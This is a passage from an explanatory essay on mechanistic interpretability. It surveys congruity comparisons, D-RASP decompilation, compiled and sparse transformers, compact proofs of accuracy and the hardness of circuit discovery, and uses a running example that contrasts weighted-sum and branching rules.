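3. They check whether each original is at least as close to its own variant as to the other original, and score 1 if it is and 0 if not.
4. They repeat this n times and add up all the scores to get s.

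The result, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks use different algorithms, each original should nearly always be closer to its own variant. Nearly every round then adds 2, and congruity is close to 0. If they use the same algorithm, each original should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The rounds then add 1 on average, and congruity is close to 1.

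Sun and Toneva tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count duplicates, compiled each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would have been hard to tell these differences from their answers on ordinary inputs.

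Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not fully explain why. The method also requires some prior interpretation, because researchers must know which components are irrelevant before altering them.

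This comparison is the more promising of the two for distinguishing a weighted sum from branches. Researchers could compile the weighted-sum rule and the patched branching rule into transformers, make variants of each, and measure which group a trained network resembles. If the network resembled the patched group, they could predict the 36 errors on differences of size 3 and then check whether the network makes them.

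But networks with similar activations don't always give similar answers. The attention head from the second section weighs correctly at β = 1 and gives the branching rule's answers on the training inputs when β is large enough. Both versions store the logarithms of the weights in the same place and copy them in the same way, so much of their internal activity would match. The 28-unit network also weighs, but it uses squares instead of logarithms. Congruity might therefore group the two versions of the head together and put the 28-unit network on its own, even though that network shares a rule with the head at β = 1.

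## Extracting a readable program from a trained network

Comparing activations can suggest that two networks work alike, but it doesn't show what either one does. Decompilation tries to show this directly by turning a network's parameters into a program short enough to read. In principle, one could then look for a line that multiplies or a line that branches. Huang and colleagues designed the language D-RASP for this purpose and have tested the idea on dozens of small transformers.

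### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Three operations build further variables:

- *Select* scores pairs of positions. If u and v are variables and A is a matrix of numbers, the score for positions i and s is u(i)ᵀ A v(s). A simpler version scores each position s by itself.
- *Aggregate* puts the scores through softmax and blends a variable's values in those shares, as an attention head does.
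- An *element-wise operation* applies some function to the variables at a single position, as an MLP does.

A last operation, *project*, turns variables into scores for the possible outputs.

The main obstacle is layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the first section left out. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. The spread depends on the whole vector, so nobody can follow separate contributions through the division. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

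((x − mean) / spread)·γ + β  →  (x − mean)·γ′ + β

If the replacement changes nothing, some D-RASP program provably has exactly the same outputs as the transformer, and one can calculate that program from the transformer's parameters. In practice, the replacement is only approximate.

The exact program is far too long to read. It has a separate variable for every path through the network, and each attention head scores every pair of variables available to it. In a network with four layers and four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000, and the program has 16,201,616 lines.

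### From 16 million lines to three

The next step is to prune the program by intervening on the network. Huang and colleagues train a set of switches, each of which can replace one contribution with a constant, to preserve the network's original answers with as few contributions as possible. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a fixed library, such as "attend to the previous position". They count an extraction as successful if the program gives the network's answer on at least 90% of random inputs. When the answer is a sequence, every token has to match.

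The 16-million-line program came from a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. After pruning, three lines remain. In plainer notation, they are:

1. `shares = aggregate(token, equal attention to all positions)`
2. `scores = project(shares, each letter's share becomes its score)`
3. `answer = softmax(scores)`

Huang and colleagues explain that equal attention produces a count of the tokens. For the string "bab", with one marker before it and one after, b makes up 2/5 of the tokens and a makes up 1/5. The program's second line ignores the markers, so the answer is b. The program extracted from a one-layer network for the same task started at 56 lines and shrank to the same program.

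Ten one-layer networks trained from different random starting values all produced the same program, although pruning left seven different sets of connections. This is encouraging given the thousands of rival explanations for a tiny XOR network, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer performs a computation.

The extracted program also omits whatever causes the network's mistakes. The one-layer network gets 1.6% of the longest strings wrong, while the program is right essentially every time. The program describes only how the network finds correct answers, but when a network generalises only partly, its mistakes most need explaining.

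### Where extraction worked

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and formal languages, in which the network must predict which symbols can come next.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Program extracted | Did not generalise | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
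| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These results are the best evidence so far that many networks that generalise contain short, general programs. Some of the successes were easy, though. In three of the nine languages, the next symbol depends on at most the current one, so the program doesn't need to use attention.

The failures are harder to interpret, because the network may contain no short program or the method may be unable to find it. Huang and colleagues think that networks which don't generalise probably contain no short program, and they regard the failures as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers". They accept that the method could miss a program if a network relies on layer normalisation or if its MLPs don't split into simpler functions, but they consider this uncommon.

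Missing a program that exists looks more common in the paper's own results. The method found no program for five languages, yet their networks were 100% accurate at every length tested. One of the five is brackets nested up to three deep. The method did find programs for depths of two, four and twelve, so it would be odd if only the depth-three network had no comparable program. For another of the five, theory predicts that no suitable program exists in the related programming language C-RASP, so there may be no program to find.

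A network trained to copy strings yields a simple program once fully trained. The program notes which symbol came before each position, finds the position where that symbol matches the current one, and copies the symbol there. Shortly before the end of training, the network was already 99.9% accurate up to length 50 and 99.2% up to length 100, but only 81% beyond that, and the method extracted no program from it. A short program did fit its behaviour at that stage, since a perfect copying program would have matched about 93% of its answers, above the 90% threshold. Extraction failed because the network's own parts stopped reproducing those answers once layer normalisation was replaced by a constant. The network may well have had the general algorithm already, as the addition network did before its test score jumped.

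Huang and colleagues also took six networks that were nearly perfect on training lengths but failed badly on the longest inputs. They tried to extract programs that matched the networks on training lengths only, and succeeded for three of the six. On longer inputs, layer normalisation began to matter and the programs stopped matching the networks, so those programs couldn't explain the failures. The researchers could not extract a matching program from the other three networks, even for training lengths, where those networks were nearly always right.

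When training was repeated, generalising and yielding a program did not always go together. Ten networks were trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols appears twice. All ten generalised, but only seven yielded programs. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, two of ten networks yielded programs, although none met the standard for generalising.

Across the tasks in the table, extraction failed for 5 of the 22 where the network generalised and for all 6 where it didn't. Failure was therefore a little over four times as common when the network didn't generalise, which makes it evidence against generalisation. But it adds little, because a tester can check generalisation simply by running the network on longer inputs.

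A failed extraction is even weaker evidence that a network uses branches. The plain branching rule for the two flats is about as short as the weighted sum, so a network that followed it cleanly should be just as easy to decompile. Extraction may instead fail because the network has learned a tangled mixture, or a general algorithm that needs the division in layer normalisation.

### What a 90% match leaves open

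Suppose extraction succeeds on a network that weighs both attributes perfectly. A program for the plain branching rule would match the network's answers on 94.9% of the training inputs, enough to count as faithful, and a program for the patched branching rule would match on all of them. The patched program would even pass on the new inputs with a difference of size 3, where it would match 90.8% of the network's answers.

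Some published programs match less well than that. Simplifying the matrices lowered the match from 92% to 80% for one of the networks that take interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. Raising the threshold would help, but the program for the two flats shows that the threshold isn't the only problem.

If the input lists both weights and then both differences, the attention-only network from the second section becomes:

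1. `weight = aggregate(token, attend two positions back)`
2. `mix = aggregate(token, attend to the differences with scores b[weight])`
3. `scores = project(mix, the value of each difference)`
4. `answer = softmax(scores)`

The list b holds one score for each weight from 1 to 5. As before, scores equal to the logarithms of the weights give a weighted sum, and scores ten times as large give the branching rule's answers on the training inputs. Nothing else in the program changes, so a reader has to check the numbers as well as the code.

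The simplification step is designed to remove exactly those numbers. The library includes a list that favours later tokens, and Huang and colleagues multiply its entries by 10,000 so that softmax gives nearly all the attention to one position. If the vocabulary lists the numbers in order, replacing b with that list turns the weighted sum into the branching rule. The method accepts a replacement that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's match with the network. If the pruned program matched perfectly, the branching version would narrowly fail, at 94.87%. If the pruned program matched on 99% of inputs, the threshold would be 94.05%, and the branching version could pass even though the network computes a weighted sum.

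MLPs cause a different difficulty, because D-RASP represents an MLP as a single element-wise operation with an unspecified function. The 28-unit network multiplies inside its MLP, and a network that follows the patched rule inside its MLP would have the same line in its program. The library has no multiplication, but it has an operation that creates a separate entry for every combination of its inputs, and a fitted matrix can then give each entry any output. Both networks could therefore end up as a table with an entry for each combination of weights and differences. The table would be exact on the training inputs but give no prediction for a difference of 3.

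Adding multiplication to the library wouldn't be enough, because the method tests a replacement by the network's final answers. A weighted sum gives the right answer on all 312 inputs, so it could replace the patched network's MLP too. A better test would compare the MLP's actual outputs with the proposed total, which reaches magnitudes of up to 18, while the patched rule might output only a difference of 1 or 2. The method already fits the replacement to the MLP's outputs, so the fitting error is available.

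Two programs from one training run may show the same effect. The task was again copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. At step 3,300, the program gave each earlier position one score for matching the current symbol and another for matching the previous one, and added the two. The later program used a table of three-symbol combinations instead. The network was almost perfect at every length at both stages. Huang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism kept changing after the answers stopped improving, and that the MLPs took on a larger role. That seems plausible, but the table may come from the library, since a table can represent any function of three symbols.

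The library can also make an MLP look simpler than it is. For an MLP with one input, the method tries a straight-line function first and stops if the match reaches 92%. When the input is a graded quantity, branches that roughly follow a line could therefore appear in the program as that line.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can find out how often such mistakes occur by testing the methods on networks whose algorithm is already known. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns code in RASP, the parent language of D-RASP, into the parameters of a transformer. ALTA, a later compiler, also allows loops. Researchers can use compiled networks as test cases. They can also check whether they have understood one part of a trained network by replacing it with a compiled part.

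*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses a trained model to try to recover code from compiled networks. This is easier than recovering code from ordinary networks, because the compiler builds its networks to mirror the code. *Tracr* acknowledges that its networks lack realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

Other researchers train networks on data but restrict them so that the result is readable. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains a modified transformer and converts it automatically into a Python program that people can annotate and step through with a debugger. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most parameters to be zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest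 circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

One of the circuits decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The circuit thus applies a threshold to a graded total, much like the last step of the weighted-sum rule.

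Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake the model would make. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice. In a very long nested list, the average should fall too low, and the model should close only one bracket. Both predictions were correct, which is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good match on ordinary inputs.

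The difference between a fragile method and a robust one can be small. Like the sparse model, Huang and colleagues' network for brackets nested up to four deep averages over the whole input. But it compares the surplus of opening brackets with the share of the start marker, which always appears exactly once. Both quantities shrink at the same rate as the input grows, so the comparison stays correct. Neither network relies on a list of cases. The sparse model fails on long lists because its threshold doesn't adjust to the length.

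It is uncertain how much of this applies to networks trained in the ordinary way. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests a shared mechanism, although a dense model could fail on long lists for other reasons. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and they describe this work as preliminary.

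By contrast, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single parameters can be explained individually in sparse models but not in dense ones. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. More fundamentally, the restriction may change which algorithm a network learns. A penalty on connections favours the algorithm that needs the fewest, which for the two flats might differ from the rule that ordinary training would find. In that case, even a reliable reading of the sparse network would not show what an ordinarily trained network had learned.

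### A control for the weighted sum and the branches

Compiled networks are most useful here as a control. Before anyone trusts a method to tell whether a trained network weighs or branches, the method should succeed on networks built to do one or the other. Sun and Toneva set a precedent when they compared compiled networks that sort with compiled networks that count. The two flats call for a harder version:

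1. Build one network that computes the weighted sum and another that follows the patched branching rule.
2. Add the weigher that misreads 3 as 2 and the mixed network with its memorised corrections.
3. Make several versions of each and disguise them, for example by rotating the internal vectors and compensating in the parameters, so that no variable has a neuron to itself.
4. Give the networks to researchers who don't know which is which. They may study the internals and the training inputs, but not the answers to new inputs.
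5. Ask them to name each network's rule and to predict its errors when differences of size 3 appear.

If ten hidden networks were each equally likely to weigh or branch, guessing would label all ten correctly with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Comparing the predicted errors with the networks' actual errors would provide a second check.

The compiler must compute each product w1·d1. If it stored the products in a table, the network "compiled as a weighted sum" would be a list of cases at the lowest level. It would also be wise to include multiplication through both attention and an MLP, because decompilation has different problems with each.

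Failing this test would be a good reason not to rely on a method, but passing it would be weaker evidence in the method's favour, since trained networks are messier than compiled ones. One could make the compiled networks more like trained ones by training them further on noisy versions of the task, then using their errors on new inputs to check that the original rule has survived.

### Measuring a mixture of rule and shortcut

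A trained network might also contain both a rule and a shortcut. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* describes a case where one can measure the mix of the two in the parameters. Its two-layer transformers learned to tell which nodes of a random graph are connected but failed on graphs made of two separate chains.

To find out why, the researchers turned to a simplified transformer that places each layer's output beside the earlier ones instead of adding it to them. They assumed that the parameters are never negative and that renumbering the nodes changes nothing except the numbering of the answers. Each layer's matrix of parameters must then have the form

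W = A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J

Here I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and J is a matrix of ones. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the small matrix A or B multiplies a full copy of I or J.

The part with I carries out a general algorithm. Let M be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link or are the same node, and 0 elsewhere. The nonzero entries of M³ show which nodes are within three links of each other. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input, so the first layer can compute M³ and the second M⁹. A network with L layers can therefore handle distances of up to 3^L links, and the researchers prove that no L-layer network of this kind can handle every graph with longer distances.

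The part with J counts each node's links but ignores which nodes they join. It treats two nodes as connected if both have many links. This usually works on random graphs but fails when a graph has two separate clusters whose nodes all have many links.

The training data determines which part grows. If many training graphs contain connected nodes that are too far apart for the algorithm, only the shortcut can get those pairs right, so training strengthens it. If all connected nodes are close enough for the algorithm, the shortcut mainly connects nodes that should be separate, so training weakens it. In one experiment with a single-layer network, both parts grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps, then the shortcut shrank. When the training data contained only graphs within the algorithm's reach, the algorithm's share of the parameters, measured by their squared size, rose to nearly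 100%.

This also explains the failure on two chains. Each chain had ten nodes, so no distance exceeded nine links, the most that two layers can handle. The network had enough layers, but its training data had favoured the shortcut. When the researchers removed graphs with longer distances from the training data, ordinary two-layer transformers generalised to the chains as well. Removing too many graphs also prevented generalisation. Single-layer networks can handle distances of up to three links, but those trained only on distances of up to two did not generalise to longer chains.

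In the simplified networks, answers on two chains were perfect once the algorithm's share of the parameters passed roughly 90%. So a network can contain some of the shortcut and still behave as if it had only the algorithm. But a part's share of the parameters is a rough guide to its influence. In the mixed network for the two flats, a few small corrections determine the answers on eight training inputs. Deleting the J part and running the network again would show which answers depend on it.

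The neat split between algorithm and shortcut depends on the task. Symmetry under renumbering the nodes allows only two kinds of matrix, which happen to correspond to the algorithm and the shortcut. In the example of the two flats, exchanging the two attributes should leave the answer unchanged, and reversing the signs of both differences should reverse it. The weighted sum, the branching rule and the patched rule all respect both symmetries, so symmetry alone could not separate them in a network's parameters.

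## What a proof would give, and what it costs

Researchers usually check an extracted program on a sample of inputs, so they can miss a rare failure. A proof covers every input in a stated set. The simplest kind is brute force, which means running the network on all of them.

For the two flats this takes 320 runs. If the network answers all 312 untied inputs correctly, its accuracy on that set is exactly 100%. That settles which function the network computes there, but it leaves the algorithm open, because the weighted sum and the patched branching rule agree on all 312. Brute force also becomes impossible quickly as the task grows:

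| Attributes | Weights | Sizes of difference | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 320 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 3,840 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 122,880 |
| 5 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 | 2.9 × 10^21 |

At a billion runs per second, the last row would take more than 90,000 years.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Knowing how the network works can make the proof much shorter. Suppose a researcher reads the parameters and finds that the network computes a separate contribution for each attribute, adds them up and answers by the sign of the total. Each contribution depends on one weight and one difference, so there are 20 to check per attribute, or 40 in all. For the last row of the table, 100,000 checks would replace 2.9 × 10^21 runs. On every untied input, the true total is a whole number other than zero, so the network must be right if the errors in the contributions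 can never add up to 1 or more.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to grade explanations. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

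The head's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in a number's size, so the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written once, that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is that calculation run on one network's parameters, which gives a proven lower bound on that network's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If the explanation of how the network works is wrong, the bound may be uselessly low, but it is still valid.

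### One proof, step by step

Suppose the input is 12, 7, 40, 25. The right answer is 40, and the network answers from the last position, which holds 25. If we ignore the order of the other numbers for now, whether a particular wrong answer beats 40 depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the input. Replacing both 12 and 7 with whichever of them favours the wrong answer more can only move the sum towards that answer. So if the network is right on both 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25, it must also be right on the original input.

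The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Order has a small effect in the real networks, and the proof allows for it by assuming the worst order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

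The average bound falls to 95.31%, because when one of these simpler inputs fails, the proof has to treat every input that relies on it as wrong. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the internals | 2^47 | 99.92% |
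| Cubic | How the network divides into parts | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | How the parts work | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder version | How the parts work | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how much the result can depend on the proof writer's skill. Two parts of the network may depend on the same number in the input. The cruder version of the proof takes the worst case for each part separately, as if that number could have two values at once. The better version first moves the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other, so its worst-case estimate is less pessimistic.

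Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and gave bounds that were lower. They also found evidence, though only suggestive, that the bound depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Some strategies simplify the attention scores to a single pattern, in which only the size of the attended number matters. For proofs of the same length, these strategies gave higher bounds for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. Even in the clearest case, closeness explained about 41% of the variation in the bound.

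*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can grade an explanation regardless of how researchers found it, and that they measure both its accuracy and its simplicity. That is an advantage over interchange intervention accuracy, which does not reward simplicity. But a good bound supports an explanation only if the proof is much shorter than the best proof available without that explanation, because anyone can attach a false explanation to a brute-force proof and get a perfect bound.

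### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the many small, unexplained errors. In the networks that find a maximum, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern, with a small remainder that looks like noise. The researchers didn't know how the remainders interact, so they had to assume the worst possible combination. The resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound trivial.

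The 28-unit network for the two flats has a mild form of this problem when differences of size 3 appear. A proof that uses only the earlier limit of 0.5 on the error in each product must allow for a total error of 1, so it can't certify the 24 new inputs whose true total has size 1. It proves only 93.9% accuracy, although the network gets all 392 untied inputs right.

With a better explanation, the proof reaches 100%. A product is off only when its weight is 1 or 5 and its difference has size 3. Both products can be off only if the weights are 1 and 5 and both differences have size 3, and then the true total is at least 12 in size, too large for the errors to change the answer. On every other input the error is at most 0.5, which is also too small to change the answer.

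Even the weaker bound shows that the network can't be computing the patched branching rule's answers, because it proves an accuracy of at least 93.9% on the new inputs and the rule scores only 90.8% there. No bound on the 312 training inputs could show this, because the patched rule scores 100% on them. So what a proof can decide depends at least as much on which inputs it covers as on how tight the bound is.

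### Verified accounts of group networks

Compact proofs have also helped explain networks that combine permutations of five items. One team had interpreted these networks as multiplying matrices, and another as running yes-or-no tests. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed.

Picture five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each item. Rearranging the items rearranges the arrows. Write ρ(x) for the matrix that does this for permutation x, and a for a fixed direction. For inputs x and y, the score for a candidate answer z is approximately a combination of sums of the form

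score(z) = −Σ (bᵀ ρ(z) b′) · ReLU(bᵀ ρ(x) a − aᵀ ρ(y) b′)

where b and b′ each run over all five arrows. This gives 25 pairs, with at least one neuron for each.

The formula accounts for what both earlier teams saw. The neurons carry matrix representations because ρ is a matrix representation, and their inputs take only a few distinct values because there are only a few arrows. The formula also explains why networks learn one of two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled the first team. The smallest set of arrows has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

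In a network that follows the formula exactly, the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer. If such a network is right on one pair of permutations, it is right on all 14,400. The proof uses this symmetry:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, using the real network's parameters and the explanation.
2. Run it once to find the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong one.
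3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised scores.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that difference.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The bound was zero for about half of the networks. The team inspected the failures and found that many did not fit the formula. In some, the direction a was not the same for every pair of arrows. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks with no such departure from the formula.

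The explanation based on yes-or-no tests gave a bound of zero for every network. It specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum is otherwise, so it does not rule out a network with many near-cancellations, which would perform badly. The matrix-multiplication account did not explain what the ReLU units do. Wu and colleagues conclude that both teams described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons together produce the answer.

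Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone might find a better way to turn the same explanation into a proof. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation. The second group's interventions, however, were only weak evidence for the yes-or-no explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that this explanation could not fit, the results still pointed in the same direction.

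### Checking an explanation one step at a time

A bound on accuracy concerns only the final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also require an explanation to match the network along the way. They split the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, and define translations in both directions between the network's activations and the explanation's variables. An explanation has to meet four conditions, each of which may fail on only a small share of inputs:

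- When both run from the start, the explanation reaches the same intermediate results as the network.
- When a step of the explanation starts from the network's own previous result, it produces the network's next result.
- When the explanation's results up to some step replace the network's, the network's final answer stays the same.
- When a single step of the explanation replaces the matching part of the network, the final answer also stays the same.

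The conditions on single steps don't guarantee the conditions on whole runs, because small errors can build up from one step to the next.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input was a list of ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, such as "x0 is true or x3 is false". The task was to determine whether some choice of values meets every condition, and the network was right 99.76% of the time. Its first layer collects the two halves of each condition in one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to lists that particular choices satisfy, and strong activity in any one of them is enough for the network to output "satisfiable".

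The network thus seems to test all 32 possible assignments of the five variables. This is a sound method for five variables, but it is closer to a list of cases than to the efficient algorithms for 2-SAT. Twenty variables would have more than a million assignments, and the layer that does the testing has only 512 neurons.

The team compared two interpretations of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if a certain set contains a satisfying choice. The other describes each neuron with a decision tree, which allows a satisfying choice to make the neuron less active.

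| Reading of the neurons | Intermediate result differs from the network's | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Any choice from a set | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision tree | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The figures are upper limits from 95% confidence intervals. The simple reading does better on final answers, so anyone who compared only those would have chosen it, although it is clearly the worse description of what the neurons do.

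The low figures in the last column also depend on how the researchers put the explanation's results back into the network. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 at this step. Without that boost, the final answer changed on 13.5% of inputs for the simple reading and 24.9% for the decision trees.

The result also depends on how precisely the intermediate results are compared. Palumbo and colleagues tested the account of the network that adds on circles. Its middle step matched perfectly when they ignored differences that never affect the answer, but failed completely when they compared the values rounded to one decimal place. These checks are also statistical and use inputs drawn the same way as the training data, so a low error rate is not a proof and does not guarantee that the account holds for unfamiliar inputs.

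### How hard it is to find a circuit

All these methods start from an existing explanation. Finding one by trying every possible circuit is feasible only for tiny networks. The network for the two flats has 28 units, so a computer could try all of the roughly 268 million subsets. With 512 neurons there are about 10^154 subsets, which is too many to try.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many natural problems about circuits in MLPs are intractable. No search method, however clever, can solve them for every network in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One is finding the smallest circuit that gives the network's answer to a single input. Accepting an approximate answer does not generally remove the difficulty.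 If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, even checking a proposed circuit may take a very long time.

More modest problems are tractable, such as finding the neurons that respond to every input in one group and to none in another. It is also easy to find a circuit for a single input that contains at least one indispensable neuron. One can remove neurons in a fixed order until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit gives the original answer and needs that neuron to do so, but it may still include many unnecessary neurons.

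The intractability results are about the worst case. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that it would fail on a given trained network. The group networks had a symmetry that reduced 14,400 checks of the idealised network to one, and other trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier. Logic solvers routinely solve large practical cases of problems that are intractable in general.

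A fast method usually provides no guarantee. It may return a circuit that is larger than necessary, with no sign that a smaller one exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate circuit discovery while keeping provable guarantees.

### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

These difficulties appear even in very small networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

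ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its structure rather than measured on examples. The smallest network in its case study has 10 parameters. It takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, which is the smaller one. Like any ReLU network, it applies a different linear rule in each of several regions of the input space. The researchers worked out the rule for each region and calculated that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate.

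ARC also counts how many surprising facts an explanation depends on, measured in bits. A check with two equally likely results counts as one bit. For this network, the signs and sizes of the parameters account for 14 bits, comparisons between slopes for 4, and two pairs of slopes that match to within one part in 2,048 for another 22, which makes 40 in total. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to its parameters, and this network plausibly meets that standard.

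Going through the regions one by one produces a list of cases, which ARC accepts only because it is so short. For a much deeper network, the list could contain far more information than the parameters.

The 432-parameter network finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found that five of its 16 neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest apart from one particular entry. They used the same idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones, or calculate how the errors in their approximations affect the answers. The handmade network therefore shows that the idea works, but not that the trained network relies on it throughout.

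An estimate need not be a guaranteed bound, so it can allow for small errors partly cancelling out. Gross and colleagues had suggested a similar relaxation to get past their main obstacle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the group's more specific aim of understanding networks' outputs better than random sampling does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide MLPs with random parameters, by calculating how each layer transforms the distribution of its inputs. The paper conjectures that such methods can match any other way of estimating a trained network's performance, given enough information about how training selected the parameters. Confirming this would be a major advance, but the result so far is for untrained networks, which have no learned algorithm to explain, so it does not yet answer the question about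 weighing and branching.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Written proofs about networks can contain mistakes, and they often describe an idealised version of the program that runs. For example, a proof may assume exact real numbers while the program rounds every result. *TorchLean* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It includes formal definitions of attention and other common components.

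AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software far more cheaply than people could. It is less clear whether anyone has used them to write proofs about the algorithm inside a trained network. Compact proofs seem well suited to this approach, because much of the work is inventing ways to calculate a bound. An AI could try thousands of strategies, and nobody would have to trust its reasoning, because the proof checker would reject any faulty argument.

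Making proofs easier to write would not remove the other obstacles. A short proof may not exist if the network relies on many unrelated special cases, and unexplained errors would still add up in a worst-case bound. Somebody also has to state the theorem. It is easy to formalise "the network is right on these inputs", but formalising "the network computes a weighted sum" requires deciding what would count as computing one.

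### What a proof about outputs leaves undecided

A proof about outputs can rule out more algorithms as it covers more inputs. Suppose someone proved that a network chooses correctly between the flats for whole-number weights and differences of every size. No finite list of comparisons like those in the patched rule could choose correctly every time, because each new ratio between the differences needs its own exception. The network would have to do something equivalent to multiplying. The pairs of gated neurons described earlier allow such a proof, at least in exact arithmetic. But a transformer that reads each number as a single token has a finite vocabulary, so a long enough list of exceptions could always cover its inputs.

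Even the unlimited proof would not show which of several methods the network uses. The network might multiply with gated neurons or use logarithms and attention. The claim that it weighs could be true of both methods, but the two would respond differently to damage or further training.

To establish which method the network uses, the theorem has to be about the network's internal states. *The price of knowing how a network computes* argues that one quantity determines both what a finite set of interventions can establish and how much work that takes. This quantity is the information distance between the network's mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make the claim being tested false. It should therefore take less work to show that a network does not follow the plain branching rule than to show that it weighs with no memorised exception anywhere, since a weigher with a single exception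 has almost the same mechanism as a weigher with none.

For the two flats, one could run every possible swap, since each variable has only 102,400 combinations of base and source. Interchange intervention accuracy would then be exact rather than estimated from a sample. The figure would apply only to the chosen alignment map, though, and a different map might give the patched rule a perfect score as well.
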